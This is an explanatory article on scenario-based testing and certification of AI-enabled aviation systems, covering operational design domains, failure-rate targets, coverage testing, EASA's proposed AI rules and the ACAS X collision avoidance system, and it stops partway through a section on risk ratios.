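# Scenario-based testing of AI-enabled aviation systems against safety-critical events

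## What a scenario-based test of an aviation system is

Scenario-based testing checks an aircraft or air traffic system by putting it into specified situations, usually in a simulator, and seeing whether something dangerous follows. Engineers use it on many kinds of aviation software. It matters most where the software contains a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because nobody can tell from its code what it will do in a new situation.

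We can introduce the terms with an example landing. A small cargo aircraft approaches a west-facing runway late on a clear October afternoon. A camera in the nose sends images to a neural network, which locates the edges of the runway, and guidance software uses the network's output to steer. The sun is low over the far end of the runway and shines straight into the lens.

That description is a scenario, which is an account of a situation and how it unfolds, including the aircraft, their starting states, the environment and any disturbances. It leaves many parameters open, and a simulator can run it only once each one has a value. For example, the sun might be 4 degrees above the horizon and 2 degrees left of the runway's centreline, with the aircraft starting 3 nautical miles out at 950 feet, 40 feet to the right of where it should be, in an 8-knot wind from the north. Setting every parameter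 produces a concrete scenario, and one scenario can yield millions of these.

The safety-critical event is the outcome the test looks for, here the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. The system under test is the software or aircraft function whose behaviour the scenario examines. Engineers need to think about where that system ends, because testing the network alone on still photographs gives them an error in pixels, which does not show whether the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. For that they need closed-loop simulation, in which the system's outputs move the aircraft and so change its next inputs. Suppose glare hides the left edge of the runway and the network marks a bright taxiway in its place. The guidance steers left, so the camera takes the next picture from further left. The taxiway may then fill more of the frame and the error may grow, or the glare may shift and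 the network may find the true edge again.

The last term is the operational design domain (ODD), which is the ranges and combinations of operating conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an ODD for this task. The runway must have distinctive markings, the aircraft must be inside an approach cone defined by six parameters, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or other bad weather. It is hard to tell from this wording whether a cloudless evening with the sun 4 degrees above the horizon counts as clear daylight, so a tester would want a numerical limit. An ODD can also be too broad. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images for training and testing landing systems, uses a tighter approach cone than its earlier version, whose cone had led to unrealistic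 landings that made it hard to judge how a network would perform in service.

### How rare a failure has to be

Regulators set the tolerable probability of a failure according to its severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five severity classes for failures in the systems of large transport aircraft.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
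|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

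The figure of one in a billion comes from a division that the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of that rate. Because the 100 is an assumption and not a count for a particular aircraft, the target is best read as a convention about how careful to be.

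One system's failures can fall into several severity classes. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) analysed a small neural network that identifies which lamp is connected to a wire in an aircraft's lighting system. Getting the lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect. If the network mistakes another device for a lamp and the system powers it as one, a fire could start, and they class that failure as catastrophic. In the low-sun landing, the class would depend largely on the crew. If a pilot is watching the runway and can take over in time, losing the runway edge might be only a major failure. If nobody can take over, the same loss could prevent a safe landing, which the FAA normally treats as catastrophic.

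Manufacturers show that they have met the target mainly by analysis, not by flying for a billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, so critical functions have backups. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But this calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and the FAA expects applicants to look for common causes of failure. A second copy of the same network with its own camera would be a poor backup, because glare from the sun could make both copies fail at once.

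### Why testing by requirement fits learned components poorly

This analysis also has to allow for design mistakes. In simple systems, engineers have traditionally found them by exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that complex systems can have too many internal states for this, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C. Engineers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones until they correspond to pieces of code, test against each requirement, and check that the tests have exercised the code. Even then, testing is only part of the case for the software's safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) says that aviation's safety record depends on people specifying and understanding every step of a component, which is a premise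 that doesn't hold for neural networks.

"Find the edges of the runway" is a good requirement, but no engineer can divide it into smaller requirements that match particular numbers inside the network. The training pictures serve as the specification instead. If few of them show a low sun, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the written requirements. Luettig and colleagues give this as one reason why the existing standards do not apply directly to machine learning. Another is that looking inside the program is of little use for verification. In ordinary software, engineers can see which branches no test has reached. A typical image network performs much the same multiplications on every picture, so testing one landing at noon may exercise all of its code without showing how it performs at dusk.

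### The arithmetic of failure-free hours

One could ignore the inside of the system and simply run it until the record is long enough to trust. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p, and none has failed. The chance of so clean a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred landings without a failure support a claim of no more than about one failure in 100 landings. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of landings or hours, and if the engineers then change the software, the hours already flown only tested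 the earlier version.

Simulation reduces the time needed. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real life, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the bound would then hold for the simulated world, where programmers decide what glare looks like and how often it occurs. Nearly all of those hours would also be uneventful.

Choosing scenarios can make testing more efficient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous glare occurs in one landing in 10,000. Showing with random landings that glare causes no more than one failure in 100 million landings would take 300 million landings without a failure. If every test includes glare, 30,000 landings without a failure are enough, because they bound the chance of failure in glare at one in 10,000, and only one landing in 10,000 has glare. This approach needs far fewer tests, but testers must already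 have identified glare as a hazard and know how common it is, and the tests don't address other hazards.

### Ways to choose scenarios

Testers choose scenarios in five main ways, and often combine them.

- Experts write scenarios by hand, from what they know to be difficult.
- Engineers divide the ODD into small regions and run at least one concrete scenario in each.
- A program draws scenarios at random from a statistical model of real operations, such as the encounter models that developers of collision avoidance systems build from radar data.
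- A search algorithm varies the situation until the system breaks a stated requirement, which is known as falsification.
- Records of past incidents supply situations that have already gone wrong once.

Coverage testing gives a combination of conditions that aircraft meet once in a decade the same weight as one they meet every day, whereas random sampling based on operational use concentrates tests on the common combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) developed a coverage procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and tried it on VerticalCAS, an AI-based collision avoidance system. They divided the range of each parameter into bins and excluded combinations that were physically impossible or not critical to safety, which removed roughly 60% of the space. The procedure then lists the combinations that no test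 has yet reached. Engineers turn these into new scenarios, run them and check again until the list is empty.

The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten bins for each of the six parameters of the landing cone make a million combinations, and adding the height and bearing of the sun, also with ten bins each, makes 100 million. Testing one point in a bin also proves little about the rest of the bin. The network may fail with the sun at 4.2 degrees even if the bin's only test, at 4.8 degrees, passed. Stefani and colleagues note that coverage is a precondition of correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

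The other methods also have limits. A search can find a failure without showing how often it would happen in service. Statistical models depend on records, and rare emergencies leave few of them. In *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI. Several worried about this shortage for learning systems, since most of the data from flights and air traffic control describes normal operations. A tester who samples from past traffic also has few abnormal events to draw on.

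### From a failure to a second test

Suppose one run ends with the cargo aircraft off the left side of the runway. The engineers first record the failure, including every parameter, the software version and the path the aircraft took. Then they rerun the same concrete scenario. If it ends safely the second time, the failure may have come from the simulator or from a random element that nobody logged.

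To find the cause of a failure, testers change one thing at a time. They can raise the sun to 20 degrees or remove the taxiway. They can also give the guidance software the runway's true position instead of the network's output. If the aircraft then lands safely, the network's output is the likely cause, and if it still runs off the runway, something is wrong in the guidance software.

Next they choose a mitigation, a change that removes the failure or reduces its risk. They might retrain the network on pictures with a low sun, or rewrite the guidance logic. They might add a safeguard, such as a check on whether the points the network has marked could geometrically be a runway, with an order to break off the landing if they could not. Or they might narrow the ODD to forbid using the system when the sun is close to the runway heading. This doesn't fix the network, but it may be the most dependable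 choice. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes safety risk management in general in similar terms, as finding hazards, assessing their risk and adding safeguards in proportion, starting while the technology is still being designed. The risk that remains, and that those responsible knowingly accept, is called the residual risk.

The engineers then re-test the system on the scenarios it failed and on new ones. The new scenarios matter because a retrained network may pass an old one only because it learned those particular pictures, and it may have got worse elsewhere. One expert whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed warned that each round of training can create new hazards.

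### Where aviation uses AI in late 2026

Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, not even in the entertainment system. A year later, Hayes and Skogstad wrote that aviation AI in Europe and the United States was confined to systems that are not safety-critical and did not learn during flight. Operators could gather new data in the air, but developers could use it to update the software only through further development and recertification.

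Since then the FAA has begun using AI to plan American air traffic. Its *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning tool that uses AI to predict traffic flows and spot conflicts before flights depart. The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence in June (FAA, 2026), and the magazine Flying reported that the first deployment would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. SMART started work around Washington on 21 September. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 of its en route control centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Specialists pass on the tool's scheduling recommendations, local managers decide whether to follow them, and human controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

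It is less clear how thoroughly anyone has tested SMART. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend it until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The nationwide expansion came 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The results the FAA has given concern efficiency. It says that 180 flights were rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each.

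AI in the cockpit is still mostly being tested and demonstrated. *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (AirPro News, 2026) reports flight tests of two AI algorithms for the French fighter's cockpit, intended for a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s. In civil aviation, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a September event at which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined ten AI systems. One of them helps crews compare their options in flight, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September.

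## European rules and standards: from operating conditions to test scenarios

In November 2025, EASA proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 that would require a developer to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that its training and test data represent those conditions. A separate EASA concept paper explains in more detail how to do this, and an industry standard is being prepared.

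### Where the documents stand

NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal's requirements are general, and a second notice is supposed to connect them to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second notice would come in 2026. That notice is not in the list of recent work that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

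The concept paper is further along. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, and applicants can already use it to prepare for an approval, although EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it would extend the guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules). In September EASA still listed Issue 03 as proposed, so developers continue to work from Issue 02.

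The industry standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing it together. EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Three companion reports, on supporting information, use cases and reinforcement learning, have a target date of June 2027, so the first users of the standard may not have them.

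The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is less detailed than EASA's concept paper. It gives principles, while the concept paper has numbered objectives and suggested ways of meeting them. The FAA distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and it wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where failures matter least. It also intends to rely on industry standards, so ARP6983 may come to matter more in the United States than any EASA document. The two agencies work together. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon as members of the group that helped to develop NPA 2025-07.

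### Levels of AI and the limit on criticality

EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide decisions and actions with people.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information (1A) or helps with choosing a decision or action (1B) | Decides and acts |
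| 2A | Can choose and carry out actions, under a fixed division of tasks | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Can do the same, under a division of tasks that changes as the work goes on | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

The landing system from the low-sun example would be at Level 1 if it only showed the pilot where the runway was, Level 2 if it steered while the pilot watched, and Level 3 if it flew an aircraft with nobody on board.

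The level does not measure how much harm a failure could do, so EASA limits that separately. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, from A for catastrophic and B for hazardous down to D for minor. In Issue 02, EASA writes that it will at first refuse components trained on labelled examples if they include items at level A or B, and will accept only level D for components trained on unlabelled data. The company must also freeze the model before approval. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as keeping both restrictions in NPA 2025-07, with an initial limit on criticality and no learning in service for safety-related systems. For now, EASA would therefore not approve a network that lands an aircraft with no pilot to take over, whatever its test results.

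The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits on AI. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The association's position would rule out much of Level 2.

### From an operation to a list of conditions

The applicant begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks, and how the person and the system share the work. It includes operational scenarios, which EASA defines as sequences of actions, in a given environment, that respond to a triggering event and aim to complete a task. For the landing, the trigger might be the pilot switching the system on 3 nautical miles from the runway. EASA also wants scenarios for degraded operation, so in another the network would stop detecting the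 runway at 200 feet.

The applicant uses these scenarios to determine the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for one part of the system, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. This part consists of the learned component and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The ODD needs parameters that nobody would list for the aircraft as a whole, such as the camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes.

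The ranges can also differ. The ODD is usually narrower, because the developer restricts the network to conditions in which it performs well enough. If the aircraft must be able to land in rain but the network can handle only dry weather, something other than the network has to land it in rain. Occasionally the ODD is wider, for example when a developer trains the network on approaches from slightly outside the permitted cone so that it performs better near the edge.

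The next step is to identify dependencies, where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. Over a west-facing runway at 40 degrees north, for example, the sun is never more than about 38 degrees above the horizon when it is straight ahead. A test that put it straight ahead and higher than that would be wasted, even though each value can occur separately. EASA asks experts on both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

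Applicants largely decide for themselves how to get from one step to the next. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this as a gap, because EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its learned component. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives what it calls the first rigorous account of ODDs for such products. Kaakai now co-chairs the EUROCAE group drafting ED-324.

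### How many tests an ODD needs

Suppose the ODD for the landing camera has only four parameters: the sun's height, its bearing relative to the runway, how wet the runway is, and the distance to the runway. Each has five bins, numbered 0 to 4. Testing every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 runs.

Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests, because it only requires every pair of values from two different parameters to occur together in at least one test. The sun's height and bearing form 25 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. With four parameters, 25 tests are also enough. If each parameter's values are numbered 0 to 4, one suitable set has a test for each combination of height a and bearing b, with wetness equal to the remainder when a + b is divided by 5 and distance equal to the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 5. Every pair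 of values then occurs exactly once.

Now suppose the network fails only when the sun is very low (height 0) and straight ahead (bearing 2) over standing water (wetness 4), which reflects the glare. The 25 tests include each pair from this trio:

| Pair covered | Height | Bearing | Wetness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, straight ahead | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Low sun, standing water | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
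| Straight ahead, standing water | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

No test combines all three values, so the system could pass all 25 and still fail on a wet evening. The 25 tests cover 100 of the 500 possible triples. Covering every triple would take at least 125 tests.

Stefani and colleagues ask for tests of every combination of parameter values except the impossible and harmless ones. Their work on VerticalCAS, the AI-based collision avoidance system, shows how demanding that is even with five parameters. These are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous instruction to the pilot. With the values grouped into bins, there are 55,296,000 combinations. They held the intruder's vertical speed fixed and ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000.

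Next they dropped combinations in which the aircraft were too far apart in altitude to end in a near mid-air collision. If only one aircraft changes altitude, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the limit is 100 feet plus the distance that aircraft can climb or descend in the time left. With 10 seconds to go, that is about 630 feet. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations. Their database from earlier simulations held 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the earlier runs for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can still miss most of the relevant conditions.

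Some of these reductions are open to question. Stefani and colleagues write that they discarded no combination relevant to safety, but they excluded aircraft that are moving apart, and the system under test can make one of those aircraft change course. For example, a faulty network could instruct a descending pilot to climb towards an intruder above, and that encounter would start from an excluded state. They also left out the previous instruction, so a combination can count as covered even if no test has tried it after, say, an instruction to descend.

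### What the data must show

In Issue 02, EASA requires the data sets for training and testing to be complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, with the same distribution of conditions as the input space. A data set can have one property without the other, just as coverage testing and random sampling favour different conditions.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into hypercubes (multidimensional bins) and counting the examples in each. It also drew on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU research project under Horizon Europe. MLEAP concluded that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement. A major difficulty is that they rarely have reliable information on how often each condition occurs.

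The project did identify some tools for finding gaps in the data. One flattens the data into a plot of two or three dimensions, where an empty patch suggests missing examples and a dense cluster suggests too many of one kind. Another compares the samples in two data sets, for instance to check whether the test set resembles the training set. A third uses entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable data are, to find regions so complex that the data set probably contains too few examples of them. These tools can reveal a gap, but finding none is weaker evidence that the data are complete, because a gap in many dimensions can disappear when the data are flattened into two or three.

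EASA also asks for a bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the component could do in service than it did in development. MLEAP studied methods for this as well, but the concept paper's assessment of the mathematics comes from an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean. A classical bound on the gap between the two error rates is

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

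where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Take d as one million, purely for illustration. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.23, so a network that made errors on 1% of its training pictures could make them on 24% in service. Reducing the gap to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 17 trillion examples. EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large models such as neural networks, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

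For now, it points applicants to bounds based on separate test data, which do not depend on the size of the model. The calculation from failure-free trials gives such a bound, since 300 landings without a failure support the same claim for a large network as for a small one. Both kinds of bound assume that the data come from the same mix of conditions as the flights, so neither applies to a new airport with unfamiliar markings.

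### The W-shaped process and what happens after approval

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, with the requirements down the left arm and the matching tests up the right. EASA's process for learned components joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers set the requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second, they convert the trained model into the software and hardware that will fly, then verify that version and check it against the original requirements. They verify again because conversion can change the model's behaviour, for example when engineers round its parameters to fit a smaller processor.

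Developers use the same test data in both rounds of verification. For safety-related uses, EASA forbids any overlap between these data and the training data. Ideally, the test data come from real operations, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the edge of the conditions in which the aircraft can fly. Simulated landings can fill gaps among real pictures of runways, but EASA would not normally accept them as the whole test set.

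The applicant has to specify at the start how the system will detect that it has left its ODD, how it will recognise inputs unlike its training data, and what it will record for monitoring. EASA told Halldale that organisations would track measurable performance indicators in service and look for deviations. Even if the software stays the same, changes in its surroundings can affect its performance. For instance, the network's error rate could gradually rise after an airport installs brighter lights.

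Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, proposed feeding findings from service back into the W-shaped development process. Their proposal borrows from DevOps, in which software teams repeatedly release a product, watch how it performs and revise it. If crews reported that the network failed to detect the runway when the sun was low, engineers would use that information to re-evaluate the component and repeat the process. This fits EASA's ban on learning in service, because each version stays frozen until a controlled change replaces it. The proposal is a concept, and it would be practical only if a revised network could gain approval without going through full approval again.

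### Testing in a loop

Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) had already described such a loop for scenario tests. An engineer writes a general model of a scenario and generates a concrete version from it. A simulator runs that version while a monitoring tool records the conditions and the system's output. The engineer then adjusts a parameter, or the stated limits of the ODD, and generates the next version.

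They demonstrated the loop on an AI-based detector of other aircraft, using the open-source flight simulator FlightGear. A passenger jet flew towards the user's Cessna and passed close by. The initial ODD covered Boeing 737s up to 100 feet above or below, at combined speeds of up to 500 knots. The detector found the jet in three of eight log entries when it was 100 feet higher, and in the same proportion when it was 200 feet higher, so they raised the ODD's upper altitude limit from 100 to 200 feet.

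The two runs are very thin evidence about the detector. It missed the jet in five of the eight entries each time, and the example has no rule for how early or how often it must see the other aircraft. Both runs also used about the same speed, 400 knots. Lukić and colleagues call the implementation a minimal working example and leave what counts as passing a test to later research. Engineers have to settle that before any real use of the loop, because without a fixed standard they can keep adjusting the ODD until it describes whatever the system does.

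Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let recorded data draw the boundary of the ODD. Each recorded state becomes the centre of a smooth bump, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, the method combines the heights of all the bumps, αᵢ(x), into one score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

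Two bumps that each give a state a score of 0.5 combine to give it 0.75. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out recorded data, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar states. If engineers know that certain states lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those states score low.

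They first tried this on artificial shapes with known boundaries. A convex hull, the usual alternative, wraps around all the points like a tightly stretched sheet, so it also encloses any hollows and gaps. On a banana-shaped region, the overlap with the true shape was 0.775 for the new method and 0.338 for the hull, where 1 is a perfect match. On a ring, the two scored almost the same.

They then applied the method to data from an experimental AI version of ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states from its vertical part and 385,925 from its horizontal part. More than 99% of the new states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the calibrated thresholds it identified only 59% of the states in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recorded encounters did not cover large parts of either.

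In a separate experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and measured how often each method wrongly included points from it. The convex hull included them 55% of the time and the new method 4%, which fell to about 0.5% once the new method had examples of the excluded states. The new method therefore stays close to the data, but it cannot be used to judge whether the data are safe. The researchers point out that it keeps a dangerous condition inside the ODD if that condition occurs in the records, and leaves out safe conditions that nobody has recorded. They see the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

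### Conditions that nobody listed

Every coverage check depends on the list of parameters. Tests can cover all 625 combinations of sun, water and distance and still include no crossing runway, whose markings might mislead a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. Adding crossing runways to the list fixes only that omission. EASA acknowledges that, for cameras, it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

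The concept paper's main technical answer is to examine the pictures themselves, using a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. The probability should be high for data from those conditions and low for other data, and engineers can check this without labelling any pictures. Real test data also help, because photographs of actual runways contain things that nobody thought to write down.

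These measures reduce the problem, but a program can only detect unusual inputs by comparing them with the examples it has. If few of those examples show crossing runways, the program may flag one as unusual, or fail to flag it because the tarmac and white paint resemble those in other examples. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their method. Two situations with similar parameters can have very different representations inside the network, so testing one may reveal little about the other.

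EASA accepts that some of this uncertainty will remain, and one of the four parts of its framework deals with the residual risk. One option is a safety net for the neural network, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explores for collision avoidance. The limit on criticality is a cruder way to contain the risk. If a network can contribute to nothing worse than a major failure, an unlisted condition should reduce the crew's safety margin without causing the loss of the aircraft.

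## ACAS X: estimating collision risk from millions of simulated encounters

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners around the world must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. They are the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and act mainly in the final minute before two aircraft would meet.

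Real collisions are too rare to test a collision avoidance system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours. Since the 1980s, developers have therefore relied on simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of real traffic. The designers of ACAS X wrote a probabilistic model of an encounter, and a computer used it to calculate the best instruction for each situation. The system contains no neural network.

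### Resolution advisories and how TCAS chooses them

Both systems begin with a traffic alert, which helps pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they issue a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed. The mildest advisories tell pilots not to climb or not to descend. Stronger ones tell them to level off, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which the system can later increase to 2,500. The system can also reverse an advisory, for example from a climb to a descent. If both aircraft carry a system, the systems exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way.

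TCAS uses rules to choose advisories. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

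Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting, and TCAS issues one pilot an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. With the standard pilot response, that aircraft will be about 460 feet lower when they pass, but only about 210 feet lower if the advisory comes 10 seconds later.

Real pilots do not always respond as TCAS's rules assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's advisory. Engineers later changed the rules to handle this case, but such changes are slow. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes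 and took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

### How ACAS X computes its advisories

ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, five quantities describe a situation: the aircraft's relative altitude, their two vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every available advisory, including no advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest.

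The designers set the basic costs. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) costs a great deal and an advisory costs a little, with extra charges for strengthening or reversing it. The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards, one time step at a time, using

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of advisory a in situation s, and C(s, a) is its immediate cost. P is the probability that situation s′ follows, the sum runs over all such situations, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The probabilities allow for unpredictable manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for differences in how quickly pilots respond. This method, called dynamic programming, took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer for the version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012.

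A simplified example shows how the costs determine when the system alerts. Suppose an NMAC has a cost of 1 and an advisory has a cost of 0.01. If the risk of an NMAC is 3% when the system waits and 0.5% when it tells the pilot to climb now, waiting has an expected cost of 0.03 and alerting has an expected cost of 0.015 (0.005 + 0.01), so the system alerts. If the designers raise the cost of an advisory to 0.03, the expected cost of alerting rises to 0.035, and the system waits.

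In flight, the sensors do not measure the situation exactly, so ACAS X keeps a weighted set of possible situations, averages the costs over them, and repeats the calculation every second.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, points out that dynamic programming can be seen as reinforcement learning for a completely known system. Real airspace is not completely known, so the ACAS X table is optimal only for the designers' simplified model, and they have to test it in a more detailed one.

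### Building encounters from radar data

That more detailed model is the encounter model. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one built from about 24 million flight hours recorded by more than 120 American radars over nine months. A companion article, *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008), gives the number of encounters as 427,367, compared with 2,387 or fewer in earlier models.

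The researchers first joined the radar returns into tracks and picked out pairs of aircraft that came close enough to involve a collision avoidance system. They excluded formation flights and approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. From the remaining tracks they extracted quantities such as airspeed, turn rate, vertical speed, the angle at which the aircraft approached each other, and their distance at the closest point.

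These quantities depend on one another. For instance, an aircraft near an airport is more likely to be climbing or descending. The researchers represented the dependencies with Bayesian networks, which link each quantity only to those that directly affect its probability. This greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In a related model for aircraft that air traffic control is not handling, the network that best balanced complexity against the available data had 9,296 parameters, whereas linking every quantity to every other would have required 7,651,840.

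To generate an encounter, a program draws the starting conditions from one network. It then draws the manoeuvres step by step from a second network, in which each turn rate or vertical speed depends on the values just before it. The encounter lasts about a minute and shows what the two aircraft would do without a collision avoidance system after air traffic control has failed to keep them properly apart.

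### What each run simulates and what engineers count

The simulator then adds the collision avoidance system. At each step, a sensor model produces the measurements that the system would receive, usually with some error. The logic chooses an advisory, a pilot model determines the response, and a model of the aircraft's motion calculates the new positions, which the sensor model uses for the next measurements. In the standard pilot model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the pilot responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds.

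The main safety measure is P(NMAC), the share of encounters that end in an NMAC. Engineers also run the same encounters without any system and calculate

risk ratio = P(NMAC) with the system ÷ P(NMAC) without it.

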